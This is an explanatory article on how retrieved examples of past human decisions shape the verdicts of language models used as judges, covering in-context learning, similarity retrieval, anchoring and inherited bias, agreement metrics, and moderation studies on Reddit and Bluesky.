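# How retrieved examples of past judgements shape the decisions of language models

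## How retrieved examples enter a model's judgement

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. With suitable instructions, it can also rate, classify and compare things. Companies and researchers now use such models as *judges* to mark essays, sort complaints, score the answers of other AI systems and decide whether a post breaks a website's rules. The people who run a judge often have a *case library*, a record of cases that humans have already decided. They can put a few of these cases, called *examples*, into the judge's prompt next to the new case. *Retrieval* means choosing the examples afresh for each new case, usually because they resemble it.

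Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, sort the verdicts of such judges into scores, yes-or-no answers, choices between two items and selections from a longer list. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write a judge with a fixed prompt as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is the item, *C* is the context supplied with it, and *ŷ* is the verdict. The context can include written criteria, reference answers and examples. The judge can use only the item, the context and what it learned in training. A judge given instructions but no examples works *zero-shot*.

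### Learning from the prompt

Retrieved examples influence a model through *in-context learning*, in which the model picks up a task from the text in its prompt while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. The examples therefore stop having any influence once they are removed from the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the idea widely known with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They typically gave it 10 to 100 examples, as many as its prompt could hold.

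How a model does this internally is now partly known, at least for small models. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three models of three to four billion parameters short lists of sentences with made-up labels. For example, a remark about cold soup and a rude waiter was labelled "bar", and one about a pleasant evening was labelled "foo". About twenty attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) write the class of each sentence into the position of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety other heads match its class against the stored ones and copy out the labels that fit, which is roughly a lookup. When the labels were ordinary words, though, Gao and Gao found that part of the answer follows the meaning of the words and bypasses this circuit. They studied only two-class labelling,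 so their account is only a hint about how a large model used as a judge weighs a case with a reason attached.

### From a case library to a verdict

The choice of examples matters a good deal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, drew random examples five times for the same sentiment task, and GPT-3's accuracy ran from 86.9% to 95.8%. On 100 factual questions, the ten stored questions closest to the new one gave 46% correct answers and the ten farthest gave 31%. They therefore proposed a retrieval procedure that later work has largely kept:

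1. Store the judged cases. Each has the text of the item and the label or rating that a person gave it. It may also have an *explanation*, the reason for that judgement. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns the writing of plausible wrong answers for multiple-choice questions, has an optional slot for one in every stored case.
2. Embed them. A separate, smaller model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar lists.
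3. Embed the new item in the same way and find the *k* stored cases nearest to it.
4. Write those cases into the prompt with their ratings, and put the new item after them.
5. Run the judge and read off its verdict.

"Nearest" usually means the highest cosine similarity. For two embeddings **u** and **v** this is

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

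The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. If the new item is (3, 4, 0) and a stored case is (4, 3, 0), the products of their matching numbers add up to 24 and each has a vector length of 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A stored case at (0, 3, 4) has a similarity of 12/25, or 0.48, so it ranks lower.

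Take an invented railway company that rates complaints from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very serious). A new complaint comes in about a broken lift, and the three nearest cases in the library have similarities of 0.74, 0.81 and 0.88. The resulting prompt might look like this:

```
Rate how serious each complaint is, from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very serious).
Give a short reason, then the rating.

Complaint: Nobody brought the ramp, so I sat in my wheelchair and
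watched my train leave.
Reason: A disabled passenger could not travel.
Rating: 4

Complaint: The escalator has been off for a week and my knees are bad.
Reason: Equipment fault, contractor informed.
Rating: 2

Complaint: The lift was out of order and there was no sign to warn us.
Reason: Equipment fault, the passengers took the stairs.
Rating: 2

Complaint: The lift is broken again. My mother uses a wheelchair, so we
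had to turn round and go home.
Reason:
```

The most similar case comes last here, next to the new complaint. *STAYKATE* (2024), a study of example selection for scientific text, also orders its retrieved cases from least to most similar. The model acting as judge then continues the text with a reason and a numerical rating, which is its verdict. Some researchers instead average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 3 and 0.4 to a rating of 4, the verdict is 3.4.

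The search in step 3 compares only the complaints, not the ratings or reasons, so it may not rank the most useful case first. In the invented prompt, the two nearest cases match because they are about lifts and escalators, while the case that bears most on the new complaint (somebody in a wheelchair could not travel) comes third. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, tested a remedy. They fetched the 20 nearest cases and had a second model, Jev, estimate how useful each would be for classifying the new item. Average accuracy over five datasets was 3.3 to 6.3 percentage points higher with the eight cases Jev rated most useful than with the eight nearest. The classifying models had under two billion parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger judges.

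### Fixed examples, written rules and fine-tuning

Retrieval is one of several ways to show a model judge a company's past practice. The simplest alternative is to use the same examples for every item. The author can choose them carefully, say one high, one middling and one low, but most of them will have little to do with any particular complaint.

Written rules are shorter and easier to inspect than past cases, but a clear rule may not be the one people apply. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which clearer written criteria, produced without human labels, made judges agree more with each other but not with humans. Past cases do carry human labels, which is the main argument for adding them to the rules. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added three fixed examples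 and some background to the written criteria for marking school essays. They measured agreement with human markers by Kendall's tau, which reflects how often two markers put a pair of essays in the same order. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's tau for the quality of ideas rose from 0.47 to 0.55, while Llama-3.1-70B's stayed at 0.55 on that criterion and fell from 0.55 to 0.51 on word choice. Both models are now old, and it is unclear whether the examples or the background helped GPT-4o, because they were added together.

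Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, typically using thousands of labelled cases, so the judge needs no examples in its prompt. But the past decisions are then spread through the weights, and the company can't identify the ones behind a given verdict. If the company changes its mind about broken lifts, it has to train the model again, whereas with retrieval it can edit the library and the change applies from the next complaint.

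### What an example can convey

An example can carry four different things into the prompt, and it helps to keep them apart.

Most obviously, a retrieved example shows the *format of the answer*, which is a short reason followed by a whole number. It also shows the *meaning of the scale*. The instructions define 1 as trivial and 5 as very serious, but only the cases show that a 2 is an annoyance and a 4 is a ruined journey. An example can also convey the *standard to apply*, meaning which facts count and how much. Two offices may agree that 4 means "serious" and still disagree about whether a broken lift is serious. Finally, an example can hint at the *likely label*. Two of the three nearest complaints got a 2, so perhaps this one should too, whatever the reasons for those scores.

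Experiments can partly separate these effects by changing the examples in ways that remove some and keep others. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave the examples random labels, which removes the standard and the hint but keeps the format and the set of possible answers. Across 12 models, accuracy mostly fell by no more than five points, and the average loss on classification tasks was 2.6 points. This suggests that examples do little more than show the model what sort of answer to give.

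However, this result doesn't transfer easily to judging. Min and colleagues used public tasks such as sentiment analysis, which a model may already know from training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes between recognising such a task and learning a new rule from the pairs of items and labels. Models have seen film reviews in training but not the railway's private five-point scale, so the labels ought to matter more for that scale. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to Min and colleagues, found that the effect of correct labels varies a lot with the set-up, including model size and prompt wording.

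Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, come closest to the case of retrieval. They tested four models of the time on nine classification datasets with five examples each, and split the gain from examples into three parts: keeping to the permitted labels, wording them in the expected way, and telling the classes apart. Random examples helped mostly with the first two, and detailed instructions did about as well. On the two hate-speech datasets, random examples made the models worse at telling the classes apart. Retrieved examples clearly improved the models' ability to tell the classes apart, and the models' answers tended to follow the labels of the retrieved cases.

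Long and colleagues then retrieved the nearest cases from the wrong classes only, and the models did worse than with random cases from those classes. So similarity strengthens the influence of an example's label whether or not that label is right for the new case. Liu (2026) found in *In-Context Fixation* that small models can treat the labels shown in the examples as the only possible answers, which is one reason the balance of labels matters.

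### Anchoring and inherited bias

Suppose the complaint about the wheelchair deserves a 4 and the judge gives it a 4 zero-shot. Two different faults could lower the rating once the prompt includes past cases.

*Anchoring* is the effect of a score or label already in view on a new judgement, beyond what its relevance to the item justifies. Suppose the form also shows the rating of the previous complaint in the queue, a 1 for a stale sandwich. That rating has no bearing on the lift. If the judge now answers 3, the 1 has lowered its answer. Anchoring is harder to identify with retrieved cases, because a 2 on a similar complaint is real evidence and should have some influence. Only the influence beyond that is anchoring, and finding it requires comparing prompts that differ only in the score.

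*Inherited bias* is a systematic error or slant in past judgements that the judge reproduces on new items. For example, the railway's staff may have for years filed every broken lift under "equipment fault" and given it a 2, without asking whether anyone was stranded. A judge that follows those cases and gives a new broken lift a 2 has understood them correctly, but it repeats the staff's failure to consider stranded passengers.

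Anchoring and inherited bias can occur separately. A judge can anchor on retrieved scores even when every rating in the library is right. It can also inherit bias from a prompt that contains no numbers, by adopting a framing such as "equipment fault" from the stored explanations. Hiding the scores may weaken anchoring, but only people who judge the old cases again can correct the library.

Inherited bias is also easy to miss. If the staff who built the library also supply the *reference labels*, the human judgements against which the judge is scored, then a judge that shares their slant will look more accurate for it. Nor will the form of the answers give the problem away. When Long and colleagues replaced every label in their examples with a wrong one, the models became much worse at telling the classes apart, yet they kept to the permitted labels as neatly as before. (Those errors were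 random. A consistent slant would give a judge more of a pattern to copy, so it might well do more harm.)

### Scoring a judge against people

Suppose that moderators have reviewed 100 posts, accepting 80 and removing 20. A judge reviews the same posts, accepting 85 and removing 15, including 12 that the moderators also removed.

The *acceptance rate* is the share of items that the judge accepts, here 85% against the moderators' 80%. It reveals a judge that is too lenient or too strict overall, but not whether it picks the right posts. *Precision* is the share of the judge's removals that the moderators agree with, 12 out of 15 or 0.80. *Recall* is the share of the moderators' removals that the judge also makes, 12 out of 20 or 0.60. *F1* combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

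$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.60}{0.80 + 0.60} \approx 0.69$$

The judge and the moderators agree on 89 of the 100 posts: 12 removals and 77 acceptances. That sounds good until one notices that a judge which accepted everything would agree with them on 80. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

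Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random, each keeping its own proportions. This gives $p_e$ = 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the result for the judge that accepts everything.

Correcting for chance agreement can separate judges whose raw agreement with humans is similar. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of items, almost the same as in the invented case, but with a kappa of 0.76. Its labels must have been more evenly spread, which makes chance agreement less likely. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares three judges with human experts on 100 samples. The top two, GPT-5-Thinking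 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, agreed with the human majority 75.3% and 73.9% of the time, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. With so few samples, the gap in kappa is uncertain.

### The nearest-neighbour vote

A case library and an embedding model are enough to reach a verdict without a judge. The *nearest-neighbour vote* takes the label that most of the *k* nearest cases have. It is the simplest baseline that a judge with retrieved examples has to beat. For the broken lift, the retrieved ratings are 4, 2 and 2, so the vote gives a 2. Weighting each case by its similarity doesn't change the result, because the lift and escalator cases, both rated 2, are also the closest. A judge could notice that the ramp case is the one that applies, and answer 4.

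Whether a model judges better than a simple vote among the labels of its retrieved examples depends on the embeddings and the task. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 three retrieved examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With a general-purpose embedding model, the vote was right 50.2% of the time, about chance, while GPT-3 got 92.0% using examples retrieved with the same embeddings. Presumably those embeddings grouped reviews by subject and style more than by opinion. With embeddings from a model fine-tuned on sentiment, GPT-3's advantage nearly disappeared, with the vote reaching 92.5% and GPT-3 93.4%.

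In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared a vote among the retrieved examples with three language models given the same examples, on six datasets. On news topics, with ten examples, the vote scored 88% and GPT-4o-mini 89%. On a dataset of offensive language, the vote scored 46% and GPT-4o-mini 70%. They also asked people to mark whether the retrieved examples were relevant to the new item, and the models' answers matched the vote more closely on datasets where more of the examples were relevant. They conclude that a vote can safely replace the model when relevant examples are plentiful. This conclusion rests on a correlation across six datasets, and they did not test whether relevance causes the match.

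Similar accuracy doesn't show that a judge is merely following the vote of the retrieved examples. On a dataset of human- and machine-written text, the vote was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 58%, but their answers agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.09).

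## Past decisions as precedents in Reddit moderation and toxicity rating

A nearest-neighbour vote counts every retrieved case, including those that have little to do with the new item. One remedy is for a judge to discard the irrelevant ones before the count. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) builds a procedure around this idea, borrowing from courts that follow earlier rulings on similar facts. Chen and Zhang posted the work in 2023 and published it in August 2025 with new experiments and a stricter procedure.

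### From similar cases to a verdict

The procedure has three steps:

1. Retrieve the past cases most similar to the new item, using embeddings.
2. Decide for each retrieved case whether it applies to the new item. The ones that do are *precedents*.
3. Take the most common decision among the precedents as the verdict. If two decisions are tied, the one with the nearest precedent wins. If there are no precedents at all, the nearest retrieved case settles the matter.

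In the published version, the model does only the second step. It gets one past case at a time, with the decision people made on it, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant". It has no record of its answers about the other cases. With 15 retrieved cases, this takes 15 separate calls to the model, and a fixed counting rule then produces the verdict.

The railway's broken lift shows the difference this makes. The retrieved complaints, from nearest to farthest, were the lift without a sign (rated 2), the escalator (2) and the missing ramp (4). If the judge accepts only the ramp case, the verdict is 4. If it also accepts the lift case, the two ratings tie and the verdict is 2 because the lift case is nearer. If it rejects all three, the verdict is also 2. The verdict can never be 3, even if a 3 would be sensible, because none of the three cases has that rating.

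One advantage of basing verdicts on precedents is that people can dispute the specific grounds for a verdict. Someone whose comment was removed can look up the precedents and object that they don't resemble the comment, or that the moderators got those earlier cases wrong.

Two details of the prompt may weaken the selection, however. First, Chen and Zhang told the model that a past decision is relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. Cases that a search has picked for their similarity easily meet this standard, and a model that accepts all 15 reproduces the vote. Second, the prompt includes the past decision. The model could in effect reach a zero-shot verdict on the new comment and then accept the cases that agree with it, so the precedents would not affect the decision. Reversing the past decisions and checking whether the model still picks the same cases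 would show how often this happens.

### Cases compared with written rules

Chen and Zhang tried the procedure on two tasks. The first was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole (where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault). The comments came from NormVio, the dataset from *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) by Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues. The second task was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5 as each of two groups of people would rate them. People in both groups had seen toxic posts, but only those in one group had also been targets of such posts.

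The participants were 35 Reddit users who said they frequented the subreddits and, for the toxicity ratings, 60 paid crowd workers. Some participants worked from 15 retrieved cases and marked the precedents by hand. Others worked from written rules, either the subreddit's published guidelines or the criteria given to the original toxicity raters. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, did the same tasks both ways. When it worked from rules, it read them all and gave a verdict directly.

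*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. For comments, the label is what happened to the comment on Reddit. For toxicity, it is the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using cases instead of rules. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if cases and rules were equally good. Chen and Zhang count p-values below 0.05 as significant.

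| Group | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 (p = 0.010) | 23.6 (p = 0.004) |
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 (p = 0.019) | 20.8 (p = 0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 (p = 0.045) | 23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| r/Games | 16.0 (p = 0.029) | 32.9 (p = 0.006) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (p = 0.721) | 10.6 (p = 0.229) |

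In four groups out of five, both people and the model matched the reference labels significantly more often with cases. On r/AmItheAsshole neither did.

The moderation results for people come from only 60 comments, with 30 from r/AmItheAsshole, 20 from r/Games and 10 from r/Coronavirus. Chen and Zhang aimed for three people per comment, which would give 30 decisions per condition for r/Coronavirus. The gain of 23.3 points there would then be a difference of seven decisions.

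The model's results have better support than the participants', because Chen and Zhang also tested the model, but not people, on additional cases. They included a third group of toxicity raters, who had neither seen toxic posts nor been targets. The model did significantly better with cases than with rules in all six groups. The gain on r/Games held up at 30.0 points, while the one on r/Coronavirus shrank to 9.2. On r/AmItheAsshole it was 13.3 points (p = 0.005), not much more than before, so the model's earlier nonsignificant result there probably reflects too few cases.

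A 20-point gain over written rules is less impressive than it sounds, though, because written rules are a weak baseline on Reddit. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a subreddit's name, description and rules and asked them to approve or remove comments. It scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals. A coin toss would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 where human moderators had not disagreed and about 0.51 where they had. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) likewise reports only moderate accuracy for models prompted with rules, which struggled with anything more community-specific than incivility and hate speech.

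On the toxicity task, cases also show the model how scores are distributed, an advantage that has little to do with precedent. The prompt with rules explains only the two ends of the scale, so a model has to guess how the group uses the middle. The reference labels are averages over several raters, so 5s are probably rare. A verdict taken from past ratings reflects this distribution even if the model is poor at telling which past posts are relevant.

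Nobody in these experiments worked from rules and cases together, although Chen and Zhang recommend combining them. People running a website that already has rules would mostly want to know what the cases add, and this comparison doesn't measure that.

### Binding and non-binding precedents

Precedents are *binding* if the verdict must follow from them, as in the counting rule, and *non-binding* if the judge can look at them and then decide freely. To compare the two, Chen and Zhang asked the participants who worked from cases to mark the precedents and then give their own decision on the item, which could go against the precedents.

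In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from rules. On r/AmItheAsshole, however, free decisions beat rules by 20.0 points (p = 0.020), while binding precedents beat them by only 3.3 points.

Chen and Zhang attribute the exception to the long, detailed comments that are common on r/AmItheAsshole. A past comment can be relevant to a new one and still have the wrong decision for it, because the moderators acted on some other detail. Unlike the counting rule, a person who decides freely can take that detail into account. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and have only one such community.

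Chen and Zhang compared free and bound decisions separately with rules, not with each other. A significant result for one but not the other doesn't establish that the two differ, particularly with so few comments. The first version of the work gives some independent support for a difference. In it, 156 crowd workers judged 48 comments for moderation and decided whether the person telling the story was at fault in 48 quarrels from r/AmItheAsshole. Accuracy on the comments was 50.8% with rules, 47.9% with cases and a free decision, and 61.7% with binding precedents. On the quarrels, it was 49.6%, 53.7% and 59.2%, respectively.

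People also agreed with each other more when precedents were binding. On the moderation task, Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) rose from −0.105 with rules to 0.328 with binding precedents. Chen and Zhang attribute this to binding precedents leaving less room for each person's own views. That would help accuracy on the toxicity task in particular, since the past ratings are group averages and a verdict based on them is steadier than one person's opinion.

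Chen and Zhang ran the test only on people, not on the model, because they could not fit all the precedents and a final decision into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. This is puzzling because comments in NormVio average about 34 words, according to Park and colleagues, so 15 of them come to roughly 500 words. In the first version, Chen and Zhang had also put all the retrieved cases into one prompt for GPT-3.5, an older model.

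That earlier experiment is the closest to a test of non-binding precedents on a model. GPT-3.5 went through the retrieved cases, identified which ones applied, counted their decisions and then gave the final decision itself. It was right on 93.8% of the 48 comments, compared with 70.8% when given rules, and on 87.5% of the quarrels, compared with 62.5%. So a model can do well when it is given a whole set of cases and no program enforces the count. But the worked answers in its prompt showed it how to go from the count to the decision, so it was hardly deciding freely, and the experiment had no binding condition for comparison. The percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary comments, because Chen and Zhang picked items on which a nearest-neighbour vote was right at most half the time. They suspected, too, that the model's training data included material from these communities.

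It is therefore unknown whether a model that reads 15 cases and decides for itself does better or worse than one bound by them. Judges given retrieved examples are usually free to decide for themselves. The result for people may not carry over to models. If binding helped people mainly by suppressing differences between individuals, a single model run at fixed settings has fewer such differences to suppress. A free model may also stay close to the count anyway, since Long and colleagues found that models tend to follow the labels of similar examples. On long, detailed cases like those on r/AmItheAsshole, binding could well make a capable model worse.

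### How much selection adds, and how many cases it needs

Chen and Zhang plotted accuracy against the number of retrieved cases, with two reference lines. The nearest-neighbour line shows the accuracy if the judge accepts every retrieved case as a precedent. Any difference between this line and the actual result is due to the selection of precedents. The *oracle* line shows the accuracy of a perfect selector, which is right whenever at least one retrieved case has the correct decision.

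With few retrieved cases, even the oracle falls short of 100%, because for some items none of the cases has the right decision. A judge bound by precedents must also get those items wrong. The oracle reaches 100% more consistently as the number of cases grows. For keep-or-remove decisions this is easy, since one kept and one removed comment among the 15 are enough. A score of 100% shows only that a correct choice of precedents exists for every item, and a judge still has to find it.

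The comparison with a nearest-neighbour vote matters more, but the significance tests compare cases only with rules. It is therefore unclear how much of the 32.9-point gain on r/Games came from GPT-4 Turbo's choice of precedents and how much would have come from a vote among all 15 neighbours. The difference matters in practice because a vote takes far less compute than 15 calls to a model, and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu has tried voting without a judge. However, NormVio may be a hard test for a vote. Park and colleagues matched each removed comment with up to two comments from the same discussion that moderators had left up, so comments on the same subject will often have opposite labels.

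The paper is slightly inconsistent about whether retrieving more cases helps. According to the abstract, the experiments support retrieving more cases ("preferring larger retrieval windows"), but the results section reports no consistent correlation between the number of cases and accuracy, and no significant difference between neighbouring window sizes (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases).

The details partly reconcile the two statements. Outside r/AmItheAsshole, accuracy tended to level off as cases were added. It did so at three cases for the toxicity raters who had never been targets and at five for r/Coronavirus, but it was still improving at ten for r/Games. With only one or three cases, accuracy varied unpredictably and in some groups dropped at first. A moderator without reference labels can't tell where accuracy levels off, so Chen and Zhang advise against using very few cases. Their advice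 is sensible, but it is a weaker claim than saying that more cases make better verdicts. On r/AmItheAsshole, accuracy rose and then fell, and even at its best it was not significantly higher than with the rules (p = 0.079).

Chen and Zhang simulated the smaller searches by taking the precedents chosen from 15 cases and dropping those that a smaller search would not have retrieved. This is a fair substitute for a real run with the model, because it assessed each case in a separate call. But people saw all 15 cases on one screen, so the other twelve may have affected how they viewed the nearest three. The experiment also varies only how many of the nearest cases the judge gets. Unlike research on Bluesky posts, it doesn't compare the nearest cases with typical or random ones.

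### What accuracy rewards

Every improvement so far has been in how well the model agrees with past decisions. Chen and Zhang shuffled each group's cases, put a tenth in the case library and used other tenths as test items. The precedents and the reference labels therefore come from the same people, so a model that reproduces those people's biases can be scored as accurate.

Scoring a judge by its agreement with moderators also puts written rules at a disadvantage when the moderators apply them unevenly. Suppose the moderators of a gaming forum remove insults aimed at fans of one console but leave up the same insults aimed at fans of another. A judge that applies the written rule evenly will lose a point for each insult the moderators left up. Accuracy alone does not show how much of the advantage of cases over rules comes from this effect.

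There is some reason to doubt the NormVio labels. The removed comments are only those for which a moderator publicly cited a rule, so the dataset leaves out comments removed for unwritten reasons. This should have favoured the written rules in Chen and Zhang's comparison. The "kept" comments are ones that nobody removed, and a moderator may never have read them. Park and colleagues warn that these comments can include violations the moderators missed, and that the dataset can carry the moderators' biases.

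Reddit's moderation logs show that a final decision can depend on which moderator reviewed the case. Alipour and colleagues analysed 4.3 million actions from 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial, that had chosen to publish their logs. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions. In many disputes, a bot removed a comment and a human later restored it. When one human overruled another, the overruling moderator had served 51 days longer on average.

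Some moderation mistakes go uncorrected. In the political subreddits, automated filters removed comments containing words such as "idiot", including one by a user who said they were scrolling through comments "like an idiot", and human moderators rarely reversed these removals. A case library built from a log of such decisions would include these removals as correct decisions.

Chen and Zhang could reply that the model is meant to copy past decisions. They want decisions that fit a group's own norms. These norms differ between groups, and the written rules capture them badly. Users also have good reason to want similar comments treated alike. If a community's moderators have settled what is acceptable there, their decisions are the relevant standard, and a judge that departs from them is wrong.

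Moderators and members may not share a standard. The Reddit participants frequented these communities, yet on r/Coronavirus and r/Games, when they were free to decide, their decisions matched the moderators' no better with cases than with rules. They may have judged badly, or they may have understood the precedents and disagreed with them. Measuring accuracy doesn't distinguish these explanations, and binding precedents raise accuracy in either case by overruling the participants. Toxicity rating has the same problem, because a person whose honest rating differs from the group's average counts as mistaken.

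Testing whether a system judges well or only copies past moderators requires comparing its decisions with labels from people who judged the test items without knowing what the moderators did. Park and colleagues suggest a more modest check, testing the system on decisions by moderators whose other decisions it was not given. This would at least distinguish a community's norms from one moderator's habits. To deal with mistakes already in the library, Chen and Zhang propose retiring outdated precedents and letting people flag those whose decisions they reject, but they tested neither proposal.

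## Similar, typical and random examples in Bluesky moderation

Chen and Zhang always gave the judge the past cases most similar to the new one. An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions, suggests that these can be the worst cases to use. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) chose examples from Bluesky's decisions in three ways, and also tested judges that had the written policy instead of examples.

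### The posts and their labels

Bluesky's moderation service attaches labels to posts, most of which hide the post or put a warning in front of it. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* that software applies labels such as "porn" and "graphic-media" within seconds. Human moderators apply "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", usually more than a week after the post appears.

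The test set, *ModerationBench*, has about 4,000 posts from March to December 2025, many with images. They come in four sets of about 1,000:

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Unsafe according to the researchers | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all of Bluesky | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | From posts with a Bluesky label, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% | 100% |
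| Near-moderated | The unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | From verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

Two of the researchers independently labelled each post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled disagreements to produce the reference labels. The first two agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.813), and most of their disagreements were over rudeness, intolerance and threats. Chen and Zhang took their examples and reference labels from the same people, but here the examples' labels come from Bluesky and the reference labels from the researchers, so a judge that copies one of Bluesky's mistakes is marked wrong.

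### Three ways to choose ten examples

Each judge saw ten examples of each of the nine labels, all taken from Bluesky's own decisions. Majumdar and colleagues chose them in one of three ways:

- *Random* examples are any ten posts with the label.
- *Typical* examples (the paper calls them prototypical) are the ten posts closest to the label's average.
- *Similar* examples (contextual, in the paper) are the ten posts with that label closest to the post under review.

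The average of a label *L* is the mean of the embeddings **e** of all *n* posts that have it:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{e}_i$$

Only the similar examples change from one post to the next, so only they are retrieved in the usual sense. Even so, their number is fixed for each label. If somebody posts a harmless joke about a football match, the judge still gets the ten closest "rude" posts, the ten closest "threat" posts and so on, however little they resemble the joke.

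The researchers added ten safe posts to these 90 violations, all from the verified accounts of news media, universities, governments and other organisations. The prompt also had a one-sentence definition of each label, but no further rules.

The open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) could not handle a hundred examples, many with images. So each model judged a post three times, once for sexual labels, once for graphic ones and once for hostile ones, with ten safe examples each time. A post counted as unsafe if any of the three calls returned a violation, which makes false alarms more likely. If each call wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts, independently of the others, the three together would flag about 14%.

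### Typical examples did best

Most models did best with typical examples and much worse with similar ones. Across ten models, the judges wrongly flagged 13.6% of randomly chosen harmless posts with typical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with similar ones. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, flagged 23.1% of all randomly chosen posts with typical examples and 49.2% with similar ones. With similar examples, it also flagged 30.9% of posts from verified organisations. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception, flagging less than 6% of randomly chosen posts with all three kinds of example.

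The most common false alarm was "rude", which the ten models wrongly applied 523 times with typical examples and 1,247 times with similar ones. Majumdar and colleagues write that its share of the false alarms grew sharply, but their figures imply that it rose only from about 40% to 45%, because the other false alarms nearly doubled. Any explanation must also account for other labels, since Gemma 3, an older open-weight model from Google, wrongly called 30 posts "sexual" with typical examples and 176 with similar ones.

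### Why similar examples may have misled the judges

Majumdar and colleagues suggest that similar examples led models to match superficial words and images instead of the substance of a label. They did not test this or any other explanation, so what follows is inference.

Violations outnumbered safe examples by nine to one in a full prompt, and by between two and four to one in each of the open-weight models' three calls. This imbalance can't by itself explain why similar examples did worse, because for any given model it was the same with all three kinds of example. But it may bias a judge towards finding violations, and may well have increased false alarms with all three kinds. Checking that would require changing the proportions while keeping everything else fixed, as controlled tests of label balance do.

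The quota explains the difference better. In ordinary retrieval, a harmless post mostly has harmless neighbours, and their labels are evidence that it is harmless. Under the quota, every post gets the same number of examples of each label, so the counts carry no information. Retrieval only makes the violations more similar to the post under review, which, going by Long and colleagues' results, gives their labels more influence. The football joke, for example, would be shown with ten rude remarks about football, while the safe examples might be a university's press releases.

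*Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) suggests using a quota when one class is much more common than the others, because otherwise all the retrieved examples may belong to that class and the model may simply repeat their label. But only about 1% of Bluesky posts get a label, so a quota of ten per label makes labelled posts far more common among the examples than they are on Bluesky.

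Similar examples may also make it harder for the model to tell safe posts from unsafe ones. *Learn to Select* (2025) points out that examples close in meaning can have contradictory labels. A post near the average of "rude" is probably a plain insult, while the "rude" posts nearest to a harmless joke are more likely to be borderline, and some may not deserve the label. In their audit, which appears to use the same moderated posts, Singh and colleagues judged only 51% of the "rude" posts unsafe, compared with all of the "porn" posts. Having people judge the retrieved examples again would show whether the similar ones have more doubtful labels than the typical ones.

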